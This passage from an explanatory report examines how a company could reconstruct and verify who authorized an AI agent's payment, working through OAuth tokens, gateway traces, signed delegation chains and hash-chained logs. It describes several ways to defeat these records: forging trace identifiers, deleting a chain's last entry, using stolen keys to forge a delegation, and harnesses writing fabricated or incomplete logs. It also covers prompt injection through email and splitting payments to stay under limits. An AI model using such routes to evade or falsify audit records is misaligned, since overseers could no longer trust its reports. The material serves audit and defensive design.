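This record would show an investigator that the payment was within the limit but that the account had to be on the checked list. The trace alone contains neither fact. The last line is still only a claim, and the company would need to support it with evidence that Maya approved.

Since baggage is unsigned, it would be more practical to pass only the identifier and keep the terms in a store the agents can't edit.

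The checklist has no separate entry for withdrawal. Ibrahim and Li represent current delegations as links in a graph, and an agent loses access when someone removes a link it depends on. A payment service can use a graph of current permissions to check whether the agent may act now, but an investigator needs to know whether it was allowed to act at 10:00:31 on the day of the payment. Ibrahim and Li require records for later audits, so a company using their design would have to log when each link was added and removed.

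They also require an agent's authority to start with a user who has the relevant permission. Under that rule, the payment agent couldn't treat its credential from January as authority of its own. The record of the second version would have to begin with the finance director, who isn't in Maya's trace.

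## Where is authorization recorded, and can it be joined to the trace?

The finance director's approval from January is missing from Maya's trace, but it probably left a record somewhere else. Before a payment goes out, an authorization server may issue the payment agent a credential, a gateway may check the call against the company's rules, and a person may approve it. Each system keeps its own log, so an investigator has to find the right entries and show that they concern the same payment.

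### Access tokens

Many agents reach services through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without knowing their password. An authorization server issues the access token that the program presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade a token it has received for a new one that suits the next service.

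Suppose the orchestrator sends the payment agent a token for Maya's request, and the payment agent's software trades it for one that works only at the payment service. Decoded, the new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "jti": "tok_2093_b",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "scope": "payments:send",
  "nbf": 1796119230,
  "exp": 1796120100,
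  "act": {
    "sub": "payment_agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `jti` is the token's identifier. `sub` is the subject, here Maya, whose authority the agent is using. `nbf` and `exp` mark when the token becomes valid and when it expires, in seconds since 1970 (here, 10:00:30 and 10:15:00). The outer `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent now acting for Maya, and the nested one identifies the agent that acted before it. The mail agent doesn't appear because it had no part in the authority to pay.

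With this token, an investigator could tell whether an action was taken on Maya's authority or under the standing credential, which the trace alone doesn't show. Under the standing credential, `sub` would identify the finance director or the payment agent itself.

Under the standard, the payment service must ignore the orchestrator when it decides whether to allow the request. It may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". If the company had barred the orchestrator from requesting payments, the authorization server could have refused to issue the token, but the payment service could not reject the token for that reason.

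The chain also doesn't record the terms of each delegation. An `act` claim only identifies the actor, so this token can't show that Maya gave the orchestrator a limit of 5,000 euros and the orchestrator passed on 4,800. The `scope` value `payments:send` contains no amount, and `scope` applies to the token as a whole. Each service defines what its scope values mean.

A blog post from the US standards institute, NIST's *Back to the Future*, mentions an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions. The company and the payment service could agree on fields such as these:

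```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "invoice": "INV-2093",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "4800.00" }
}]
```

The account number is harder to include, because Maya didn't know it when she made the request. If the orchestrator requested a token after the mail agent's search, the server might add account 7731 to it, and the false number would then look authorized.

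A token without an `act` claim doesn't prove that Maya made the request herself. If the payment agent's software presents Maya's token but not its own, the new token can name only Maya, and the payment service can't detect that an agent is involved. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Even if the software presents both tokens, the authorization server determines whether the new token names both parties.

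After the exchange, the old and new tokens are largely independent. If Maya then cancels her request, the server may revoke the orchestrator's token while the payment agent's token stays valid until 10:15. Some systems revoke the new token along with the old one, but the standard doesn't require it. The standard also has no claim for the old token's identifier, so an investigator needs the authorization server's log to see that one token came from the other.

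Another claim, `may_act`, names a party that is allowed to act for the subject. If Maya's original token named the orchestrator in this claim, the token would show that the orchestrator was eligible to act for her before it did so. This makes `may_act` closer to a delegation record than `act`, but like `act`, it has no amount or expiry of its own.

### Drafts for agents' tokens

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is discussing how to adapt them to AI agents. Most of this work consists of drafts, which expire after six months unless someone updates them.

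*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) may be the draft with the broadest support. Its six authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, and by September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. The draft applies existing standards and defines no new protocol. It puts the user in `sub`, as in Maya's token, but puts the agent in `client_id`, a claim that identifies the program that requested the token. An investigator who searched only the `act` claims would miss agents that appear only in `client_id`.

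According to the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), OAuth has no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token or to classify them by type. The draft addresses both gaps. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that the exchange standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain of actors over several exchanges. Their draft defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Maya's company might want the full chain for its investigators, while an outside firm might prefer to reveal only the current actor.

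Another group of drafts concerns transaction tokens, each of which covers one transaction. An ordinary access token usually works for many requests, so its identifier might lead an investigator to ten payments. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token designed to carry the user's identity, the program's identity and the authorization context through a chain of services. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the token can include the amount and a unique transaction identifier, and nobody can reuse it with a different amount. It works only within one trusted domain, such as the payment company's internal services.

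*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding the agent's identity in an `act` claim so that services deep in the chain can still identify it. A later version, on the IETF's website, adds a claim for information about the whole chain of agents and puts the agent itself in `sub` when it works independently. If the payment agent paid overdue invoices every Friday under its credential from January, its tokens would then name the agent as the principal and omit the finance director.

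A few drafts focus on the user's consent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a way for users to authorize agents to act for them, but the draft expired in February 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with access policies and delegation over several steps.

None of this specifies how Maya's sentence becomes a permission. Kasselman and colleagues call an agent's task its "mission" and expect someone to translate it into access requests before the agent applies for a token, but they leave the method out of scope. If the orchestrator turned "pay this invoice" into permission to pay any invoice, the token would accurately record a permission that Maya never gave.

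### Access logs at cloud providers

Cloud providers log who called their services, and some log entries have fields for the party behind the caller. These are the main fields in Amazon's and Google's logs:

| | AWS CloudTrail | Google Cloud Audit Logs |
|---|---|---|
| The caller | `userIdentity` | `authenticationInfo.principalEmail` |
| The party behind the caller | `sourceIdentity`, `onBehalfOf` | `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` |
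| The access decision | An error code if AWS refused the call | `authorizationInfo.granted` |

In AWS, a program often takes on a role, which is a set of permissions with temporary credentials. By default, the log identifies the role and the session, which is why calls by Bedrock agents trace back to a service role. A company can also set a `sourceIdentity` when the session starts, and AWS keeps that value for the whole session, even if the program switches to another role. If the company sets it to `maya`, an investigator can see that name on every call in the session. But AWS takes the value from the software that starts the session, so the log will show the wrong name if that software sets it incorrectly.

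`onBehalfOf` identifies a user from AWS's own directory service. It appears only if the application passes along that user's identity, and many agent applications do not.

Google's `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` field lists, in order, the accounts that obtained access by impersonating a service account. If the orchestrator's account impersonated the payment agent's account, both would appear. If the payment agent logged in directly with its own key, the field would be empty, regardless of who had asked for the payment.

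These fields record how one account gained use of another, but not the task, the invoice or the limit. They also cover only the provider's own services, so the logs might show the mail agent reading a file in cloud storage but not the transfer at the bank.

### The Kubernetes proposal

An access check can also leave its result in the trace. The proposal for tracing agents on Kubernetes describes how a gateway between agents and tools would record one:

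1. The agent sends its request with the trace context and with baggage that contains `user.id` and `agent.id`.
2. The gateway creates a span for the access check. `event.action` is the decision, allow or deny, and `event.outcome` shows whether the check itself worked.
3. Below that span, the gateway creates another for the rule that decided the outcome.

In the proposal's example, an agent tries to call `delete_customer_data` for customer 12345, and the gateway refuses. With most fields removed, the trace is:

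```
gen_ai.tool.call            delete_customer_data     status: OK
  mcp.gateway.request       HTTP 403                 status: ERROR
    mcp.authorization       crm_data_access_policy   action: deny
      mcp.authorization.rule  default-deny           action: deny
    mcp.audit.log           authorization_failure    status: OK
```

`default-deny` means that the gateway refused the deletion because no rule allowed it. The rule's span includes `security_rule.implicit: true` to distinguish this default from any written rule of the same name. According to an error message, the role `support_agent` lacks the privilege to delete customer data.

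In this example, the check has the outcome "success" because it ran properly and produced a refusal. The agent's own tool call has the status "OK", although the gateway rejected it, so an engineer who searched only the agent's spans for errors would not find the refusal.

For Maya's payment, the gateway might record:

```
mcp.authorization           supplier_payments        action: allow
  mcp.authorization.rule    clerks-up-to-5000        action: allow
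```

The two spans show that the company's rules let a clerk's agent pay 4,800 euros, but not that Maya asked for the payment. If the orchestrator had made up the task, the gateway would have applied the same rule and written the same spans. The baggage might contain Maya's name in both cases.

By default, the proposed trace also records only the rule that decided the outcome. Suppose the company had another rule about payments to new accounts that failed to match because of a misspelled field name. The trace would not include that rule unless the gateway recorded rules that had no effect. The proposal allows this and describes it as useful for audits.

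### The five-plane evidence record

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes keeping the whole delegation chain with each decision. In this design, a "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may go ahead, and four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision with the company's existing security tools. A single evidence record connects the decision to what each plane did.

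Most access systems check one identity, usually the latest caller. Tallam argues that this throws away the information needed to judge whether the chain confers the authority that the agent is using. The five-plane design checks a "composite principal", meaning the full chain from the person to the last agent. The agent's authority is whatever all the parties in the chain have in common, provided that it has not expired:

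```
Maya             pay INV-2093, up to 5,000 euros
orchestrator     pay INV-2093, up to 5,000 euros
payment agent    pay any invoice, up to 50,000 euros
-------------------------------------------------------
in common        pay INV-2093, up to 5,000 euros
```

The system would therefore refuse to pay 48,000 euros, even though the payment agent's own permission covers it. This is nearly the opposite of the rule in OAuth token exchange, where services ignore earlier actors. A company using both would have to apply Tallam's check before the request reached the payment service, or change how the service reads tokens.

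Besides allowing or denying an action, the system can pause it, pass it to a person, modify its arguments, defer it, roll it back or narrow the agent's permissions. A record that the system had reduced a payment from 5,200 to 5,000 euros would be much more useful to an investigator than one that contained only "allow".

Tallam built the decision-making part of the architecture and reports that it limited authority correctly and produced usable evidence in every trial, taking a few millionths of a second per decision. Tallam has not yet tested the full architecture with working agents on a benchmark. The architecture would not necessarily have stopped Maya's payment, since the chain permitted the amount and the invoice. It could have done so if someone had included a condition that the account must be on the checked list.

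### Approvals

Coding agents record when a user accepts a tool call, but Kasselman and colleagues do not count that confirmation as authorization by itself. Their draft requires the agent's software to connect it to a permission from the authorization server. For example, the server could send a request to Maya's phone, where she could approve or refuse it without giving the agent her password. The server would then have a record of her answer separate from the agent's.

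An approval is more useful if it identifies exactly what the person approved. In a white paper from the company ChainIT, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe doing this with a digest, a short code that software calculates from the details of a transaction. The details include the payer, the recipient's account, the amount and the currency. If anyone changes one of them, the digest changes:

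```
Maya approves        4,800 EUR to account 7731    digest 9c41...
agent sends          4,800 EUR to account 7731    digest 9c41...
agent sends instead  4,800 EUR to account 7713    digest e20b...
```

An investigator can match the approval to the transfer by comparing the digests, even if the two systems share no other identifier. The comparison would also show if an agent miscopied the account number after Maya approved it, but not if the number on her screen was already false, because she would have approved the wrong account.

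People also approve requests without reading them. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which an agent asks so often that users click "allow" by reflex. The log would then contain hundreds of genuine approvals, but a company could not rely on them as evidence that anyone had considered the payments.

### One payment in five records

Suppose Maya's company has all of these systems, and Maya approved the orchestrator's access on a login page ten seconds before the run began. An investigator could then assemble this table:

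| Record | Kept by | What it shows | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authorization server | At 9:59:50 Maya let the orchestrator pay INV-2093, up to 5,000 euros | `grant_2093` |
| Token exchange | Authorization server | At 10:00:30 the payment agent got a token to act for Maya | `grant_2093`, `tok_2093_a`, `tok_2093_b` |
| Policy decision | Gateway | At 10:00:31 the rule `clerks-up-to-5000` allowed the call | `tok_2093_b`, trace `7c1e…2e93` |
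| Tool call | Trace store | The payment agent called `send_payment` for 4,800 euros to account 7731 | Trace `7c1e…2e93`, span `f6c8…b13a` |
| Transfer | Payment service | At 10:00:32 the bank accepted the transfer | `tok_2093_b`, transfer `pay_88106` |

She can start with the transfer and use the token's identifier to find the exchange, and from there Maya's approval. She can use the same identifier to find the gateway's decision, which contains the trace identifier. The trace leads her to the orchestrator and the mail agent. If the company has a provenance record, she can use it to find the email.

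The result answers most of the investigator's five questions. Maya authorized a payment of up to 5,000 euros, and the payment agent used her permission while it was valid. The table also shows that neither the approval nor the rule covered the account number.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven things: the chain of principals, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of the permission, the time and session, and evidence of where the content came from. In Maya's case, no single record has all seven. The token has the chain and a coarse scope, the approval has the limit, and the trace has the operation and its arguments.

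The join requires at least one record with both the token's identifier and the trace's. The gateway is a good place to create that record because it receives both identifiers in the same request. Kubernetes' proposal has no attribute for the token's identifier, so the company would have to add one. The company should not log the whole token, since anyone who can read the log might use the token. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging the identifier or a hash (a code calculated from the token).

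Agents need lasting identifiers too. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft whose author works at Anthropic, would give each agent on a shared platform an identifier that the platform never reassigns. Without this rule, `agent_5512` could be one customer's payment agent in December and another customer's travel agent by March.

### Where the join fails

The authorization server may never receive the trace identifier. The token exchange standard has no parameter for it, so the server records it only if the agent's software sends the trace header with the request and the server's software supports tracing. The company may also keep only a sample of its traces to save money, in which case some of the gateway's decisions would contain identifiers for traces that were not kept.

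Some tokens are opaque, meaning that they contain nothing an investigator can decode. A service that receives one has to ask the authorization server what it means. Kasselman and colleagues prefer opaque tokens where possible because they reveal less about users. But after a token expires, the server normally answers only that the token is inactive. By the time the supplier complains, the investigator can recover Maya's name from the token only if someone logged the server's answer in December.

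Different retention periods can also make it impossible to link an approval to its trace. AWS keeps CloudTrail event history for 90 days unless the company sets up longer storage. Google keeps administrative change logs for 400 days but data access logs for only 30 days by default, and for most services the company has to turn on the data access logs first. If the company keeps traces for two weeks and approvals for seven years, then after two weeks it can still prove that Maya approved a payment but not which agent's work led to it. The company has to keep every record in the table for as long as it may have to answer questions about a payment.

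Records are hardest to connect when they belong to different organizations. If an outside firm runs the payment agent, the firm's own authorization server may issue a new token with a new identifier. Maya's company can see that it sent the firm a token, and the firm can see which token its agent used at the bank, but neither can connect the two tokens without the other's log. The firm may also start a new trace, in which case the trace identifier can't connect the records either. Transaction tokens don't solve this because they are for use within one trusted domain. The two companies could agree in their contract on a shared reference, such as the invoice number, and on how quickly each must hand over its logs.

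### Using telemetry to enforce rules

Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested whether staff watching a dashboard of traces would notice unauthorized actions in time, and compared this with systems that enforce rules automatically. Their five agents processed online orders that contained EU customers' personal data. In each of ten runs, the researchers planted 25 violations among 500 operations, such as unauthorized access and sending data to the wrong region.

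| System | Violations prevented | Typical time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry with a Langfuse dashboard | 27.1% | 15.2 seconds |
| Access rules in Amazon's Cedar language | 76.8% | 112 milliseconds |
| Checks at each agent, as in NeMo Guardrails | 78.8% | 45 milliseconds |
| A central gateway | 89.4% | 340 milliseconds |
| Pathak and Jain's system | 98.3% | 8.4 milliseconds |

Pathak and Jain's system adds attributes to OpenTelemetry spans for the type of data, where it may go and which agents have handled it. These attributes help reveal violations in which each step looks acceptable on its own. In their example, an order agent passes a European customer's details to a shipping agent, which passes them to an analytics agent in the United States. The systems it was compared with did not have this information, so the comparison shows the value of tracking data between agents more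 than the quality of the systems' rules.

The 27.1 percent prevention rate for dashboards is hard to interpret. Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented only if something blocked it before the operation finished, but they say the dashboard setup had no automated enforcement. They don't explain what blocked more than a quarter of the violations. Also, 27.1 percent of the test's 250 violations is 67.75, which is not a whole number. The 15-second delay is better evidence that dashboards are too slow, since Maya's transfer took two seconds.

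Their own system might also act too late to stop a payment. It typically intervenes 127 milliseconds after a span ends, which can stop the next step of a longer operation, but the span for `send_payment` ends after the bank has accepted the transfer. To stop the payment, the company needs a check before the call, as in Kubernetes' gateway.

In a separate test on 12,000 traces, about 37 violations went undetected. In about nine of them, a timeout or retry had cut the delegation record short, leaving the chain incomplete. Timeouts and retries are common in real systems, so a company that joins its authorization records to its traces should test these cases first.

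### Requirements and standards work

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for authorizing agents from a review of 89 sources, and rate existing mechanisms as strong, partial or absent on each. They find the largest gaps in enforcement at the moment of a tool call and in what they call aggregation bounds, which limit what an agent can do by combining individually permitted steps. Such combinations are hard to see in a log that records each decision separately. If the payment agent split a 20,000-euro payment into five, the gateway would record five correct decisions, each allowing 4,000 euros.

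They also conclude that few documented deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within the authority that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterward. Reviewers based these ratings on published descriptions, so a mechanism with a strong rating could still fail in practice.

In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how it might convey what it intends to do. They list OAuth and MCP among the standards the project may use. Galluzzo (2026) said in a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments. The project starts with agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for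 later.

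## Can the record be forged, altered or left incomplete?

The five records of Maya's payment are useful only if nobody has changed them and no important entry is missing. Ordinary settings and faults probably cause more of the gaps than forgery does.

### Ordinary gaps

Many companies keep only a sample of their traces. If the software keeps one request in a hundred at random, there is a 99 percent chance that it discarded Maya's trace. Other software waits until each trace is complete, then keeps those with errors or unusual delays. This works well for finding faults, but every program in Maya's run finished normally, so the software might discard her trace too. Keeping every trace that contains a `send_payment` call would be safer.

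Programs often hold finished spans in memory and send them to the store in batches, so a crash can lose them. If the payment agent's span disappears, the loss is easy to notice because the `send_payment` span still lists the missing span's identifier as its parent. But if the `send_payment` span disappears and it had no child spans, the trace looks complete, just as it would if nobody had instrumented the tool.

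Redaction can remove the detail an investigator needs. A filter that masks account numbers protects suppliers, but it also hides whether an agent changed 7731 to 7713. The filter should at least mark what it removed, since an empty field could also mean nobody recorded the number.

The program that writes the log can also leave things out. This program is usually the agent's harness, the code that passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared harness records with a separate log kept outside the harness. One harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, either for this reason or for one other. If the payment agent's model had first asked for two payments at once, a harness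 like this would have recorded only its second, corrected attempt.

Such gaps were uncommon overall. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. But a reader could not have identified those 33 from the records alone.

### Why trace identifiers and baggage prove nothing

Any program that has seen a trace identifier can reuse it, and the header doesn't show who wrote the identifier there. A compromised payment agent could record an unrelated transfer with the identifier of Maya's trace and name the orchestrator's span as the parent. The store would normally add the transfer to her trace under that span.

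Baggage is also unsigned and has the same weakness. An encrypted connection keeps outsiders from changing the headers, but it doesn't stop the sender from writing something false. An investigator should treat both as claims by the sender and check them against a record the sender couldn't have written, such as the authorization server's log.

### Hash chains and signatures

A hash is a short code that changes if the data behind it change, like the digest of a payment that Maya approves. In a hash chain, each log entry also includes the previous entry's hash:

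```
     contents                               previous   own hash
1    mail agent reported account 7731       0000       a41f
2    orchestrator prepared the order        a41f       7c02
3    payment agent sent 4,800 euros         7c02       e95b
```

If someone changes the account number in entry 1, that entry's hash no longer matches the `a41f` recorded in entry 2. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash, which is easy for anyone who controls the whole log. They could also delete entry 3, and the first two entries would still match.

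The defense against someone who rewrites the log is to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls outside the machine they run on, lets operators copy this hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. To protect privacy, the software can also erase the contents of old entries after a set period. It keeps the hashes and decisions, so investigators can still verify the chain. They could then show that the system had allowed a call, but might no longer be able to read details such as an account number.

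A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs data with a secret private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the data change after signing, the check fails. Anyone can calculate a hash, but making a valid signature requires the private key, so the signature also shows whose key was used.

Neither method ensures that the original entry is true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

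*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log passes every check but lists three emails when the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

Zhao also proves that a signed log can't establish its own completeness. Two histories can have identical logs even if, in one of them, the agent also sent an unauthorized email and left it out. The claim that every email was authorized is then true in one history and false in the other. Anyone who reads only the log must give the same answer for both, so they can't safely confirm the claim. But one email with no matching permission is enough to disprove it, provided that the log of permissions is complete.

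### A second record

An investigator can check a log against one that somebody else kept. Dai and colleagues recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started and the files it changed, then compared this record with the harness's own log. Entries missing from the harness's log were omissions, and entries found only there had been fabricated or changed.

Using rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of the 66 alterations the researchers planted. It reported no fabrications in 84 unaltered records, though it found SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of them. When language models read other altered records without the second log, the most reliable model noticed about half of the changes. The tests covered short programming tasks, so they don't show how well the method would work on payments.

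The second record also needs protection from the company that runs the agents. In this test, the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside log exactly. Maya's company could compare its logs with the bank's. That would reveal a transfer missing from the company's logs, but not a missing message from the mail agent.

### Human Delegation Provenance

Signatures can also protect the chain of delegation. Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol that Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes, puts a person's authorization in a signed token that travels with the task. Each agent that takes part adds an entry, called a hop. For Maya's payment, a simplified token might contain:

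```
header:     token_id, session_id
            issued 10:00 on 1 December, expires 10:00 on 2 December
principal:  id: maya, id_type: opaque
scope:      intent: "Pay invoice INV-2093, at most 5,000 EUR"
            authorized_tools: [read_mailbox, send_payment]
            data_classification: confidential
            network_egress: true
            persistence: true
            max_hops: 3
chain:      1  orchestrator   parent 0  "arrange the payment"
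            2  mail_agent     parent 1  "find the supplier's account"
            3  payment_agent  parent 1  "pay 4,800 EUR to account 7731"
signature:  made with the issuer's key
```

The issuer is the system that creates the token, here the company's own software. Its first signature covers everything except the chain, which is still empty at that point. Each hop then gets a signature that covers the hop itself, all earlier hops and the first signature. A program that receives the token makes seven checks:

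1. It supports the token's version.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The issuer's first signature is valid.
4. The hops' numbers have no gaps or duplicates.
5. Each hop's signature is valid.
6. The chain has no more hops than the token allows.
7. The token belongs to the current session.

These checks need only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time, so they work without a network connection. But they can't detect that Maya has cancelled her request. Tokens last 24 hours by default, but Dalugoda recommends minutes for sensitive uses. An investigator who runs the same checks weeks later will get a rejection at step 2 and has to check the signatures separately.

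In the protocol's current version, 0.1, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a valid signature doesn't show that the payment agent wrote the entry. Surapani and colleagues credit the protocol with proving who signed each hop, but that signer is always the issuer. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2. Maya doesn't sign anything in version 0.1 either, so the company's software could create a token in her name without asking her.

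The last hop is also easy to remove. Dalugoda writes that removing a hop makes the checks fail for that hop and all later ones, but nothing comes after the last one. If the payment agent deleted its own entry, the other two entries would still have valid signatures and correct numbers, and the token would pass all seven checks.

The protocol explicitly doesn't cover theft of the issuer's key, and it doesn't keep the token's contents secret. It also doesn't check whether an action is within the stated scope. The 5,000-euro limit is ordinary text in the `intent` field, so a 48,000-euro payment would pass unless another program enforced the limit.

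### Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol in which each agent signs with its own key when it delegates. The first block of the token contains the original permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the number of further delegations allowed. Later blocks can only narrow these terms. If the orchestrator tried to give the payment agent more authority than it itself had received, verification would fail.

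Each token's budget is a ceiling, not a running total, so the payment agent could use a 4,800-euro token for two payments of 4,800 euros each unless other software added them up.

When the agent finishes the work, it can add a block with a hash of the result and the cost. By default, this block is only the agent's own report. The agent that delegated the work, or an outside reviewer, can check the result and add another signature.

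The protocol rejected all 600 attacks in a test of six types. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the types but allowed agents to delegate too many times or leave the purpose of a delegation blank. The protocol's check for a purpose is weak, since any text would pass it. Prakash also excludes harmful actions within the permitted scope, such as Maya's payment.

### What happens when someone steals an agent's key

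Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, study agents run by different companies. In their system, the software that hosts an agent signs a hash of everything the agent releases, so an investigator can check which company released a particular message. A separate part of the record shows which agent delegated the work, and Liu and Yu compare three ways of protecting that part.

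In a signed list, the child's record contains a hash of its parent's record, and the child's company signs the result. A Merkle chain instead uses one combined hash of all the records so far, which makes it possible to prove that an ancestor belongs to the chain without sending every record. Again, only the child's company signs. In the co-signed graph, the parent's and child's companies both sign a statement that contains a hash of the parent's record and every field of the child's.

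Suppose a thief steals the key of the firm that runs the payment agent, sends 9,000 euros to an account of their own, and wants it to look as if Maya's company ordered the payment. In the list or the Merkle chain, the thief can:

1. Copy the orchestrator's record, which isn't secret.
2. Calculate the hash that links a new payment record to it.
3. Sign the new record with the stolen key.

The hash is correct and the signature is valid, so the verifier accepts the false parent. The co-signed graph also requires a signature from Maya's company, which the thief can't make. A signature from an earlier payment wouldn't work either, because it covers that payment's details, including a number the system uses only once.

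| Stolen keys | Attack | Signed list and Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | Claim a parent that never agreed | Accept | Reject |
| Parent's | Change the parent's record after a child has referred to it | Reject | Reject |
| One company's | Rewrite later records that all belong to that company | Accept | Accept |
| Both companies' | Invent a delegation between them | Accept | Accept |

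The first two designs are weak because of who signs, not because they use only one signature. In Prakash's protocol, the delegating agent signs the delegation, so a thief with only the payment agent's key should not be able to forge a delegation from the orchestrator. The co-signed graph adds proof that the child's side accepted the work.

The parent's signature in the co-signed graph also comes late. It covers a hash of the child's output, so the parent can't sign until that output exists. In the live test, the child had already called its tool by then. If the tool makes a payment, the parent might not sign until the money has gone out. The signature would still help an investigator, but the company would need a separate check to stop the transfer.

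### The tests of the co-signed graph

Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks on one computer for each of three setups: no evidence, the signed list and the co-signed graph. In each task, a parent agent found a child agent through A2A, and the child called an MCP tool and used a local language model. Tasks took an average of 813.1 milliseconds with the co-signed graph and 770.8 without evidence. All 30 co-signed records passed verification. The signed list accepted a false claim signed with only the child's key, but the co-signed graph rejected it.

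The difference of 42.3 milliseconds is only a rough measure of the added time. The signed list took longer, at 826.2 milliseconds, even though it requires less work, so much of the variation probably came from the language model. Creating and checking the co-signed evidence took about 28 milliseconds.

In a second test on three Amazon cloud servers, all 1,000 valid paths passed verification. Creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0. These times exclude encrypted connections, a key management service, the language model and a production authorization service. The servers also weren't run by separate companies, which might refuse to sign or go offline. If the parent doesn't sign, the delegation fails, so an outage at Maya's company could stop the payment firm from completing its work.

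The design also depends on a trusted list of companies' public keys. If a thief could add a company to the list, the verifier would accept that company's signatures.

### Storing the record before the action

In the design described in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), an action can't run until its record is in storage. A gateway outside the agent receives each tool call and checks it against the company's rules. It then records the action, its parameters, the agent, the permitted scope and the decision in a hash chain. If storage is unavailable, the gateway refuses the call.

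The resulting audit trail is complete only for actions that pass through the gateway. Muruaga claims that it is complete because no action can run without evidence, but if the payment agent can run a script that contacts the bank directly, the transfer will leave no record at the gateway. The design assumes that nobody can bypass or compromise the gateway or the store.

The paper also describes the rule in two ways. One passage requires the gateway to check that the store is reachable, and another requires it to save the record first. The claim holds only under the second version, because a reachable store can still fail to save the entry.

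Even then, the trail shows what the gateway allowed, which may differ from what happened. If the connection to the bank fails after the gateway saves the entry, the record will show an approved payment that never went out. The entries also don't include results, so an investigator would see that the mail agent had called `read_mailbox`, but not the email with the false account number.

If someone deletes the newest entries, the remaining chain is still valid, as Muruaga acknowledges. The company needs either an outside copy of the latest hash to detect this or a store that doesn't allow deletions to prevent it. The reported delay of less than a millisecond per call doesn't include writing to the store, and a store outage would stop every payment. Many companies would accept that for bank transfers but not for reading email.

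### What a valid signature cannot show

Surapani and colleagues distinguish proving that someone used a key, which signatures can do, from proving that a person intended the result. Signatures can't prove intent because a person approves a general goal and a language model chooses the steps. More cryptography wouldn't solve this. The researchers suggest asking people to approve important actions, or proving mathematically that an action falls within the original instruction.

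Maya's payment could have valid signatures at every step and still go to the wrong account. The mail agent would sign the account number it found, the orchestrator would sign the order, and the payment agent would sign the result. The signatures would help an investigator rule out later changes to the record, but they wouldn't show that the email was genuine or that it was wise to pay a new account without calling the supplier.

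They also can't show that an agent was free of planted instructions. If an email persuades the payment agent to send money, Liu and Yu's software will correctly sign the output the attacker wanted. Dalugoda acknowledges that a manipulated agent could add a genuine hop with a misleading summary.

In one of Muruaga's tests, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4 percent of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded. Each successful attack used a single action that the agent was allowed to take, so the gateway would have recorded it as permitted.

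### How many systems use signatures

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests. Dalugoda cites this figure as evidence that signing is rare. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't identify the user or show what they authorized. The index relies on public information and developers' replies up to 31 December 2025, so it would miss signing that was undocumented or began in 2026.

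Dai and colleagues reported in September 2026 that none of 16 agent frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept logs that allowed only additions, but the frameworks wrote those logs themselves. Language models made these assessments by reading the source code, and two models agreed on 15 of the 16.

The signing protocols are at an early stage. Human Delegation Provenance and the Agent Identity Protocol both have working code, but Surapani and colleagues rate the evidence for the Agent Identity Protocol's type of token as between a concept and a prototype.

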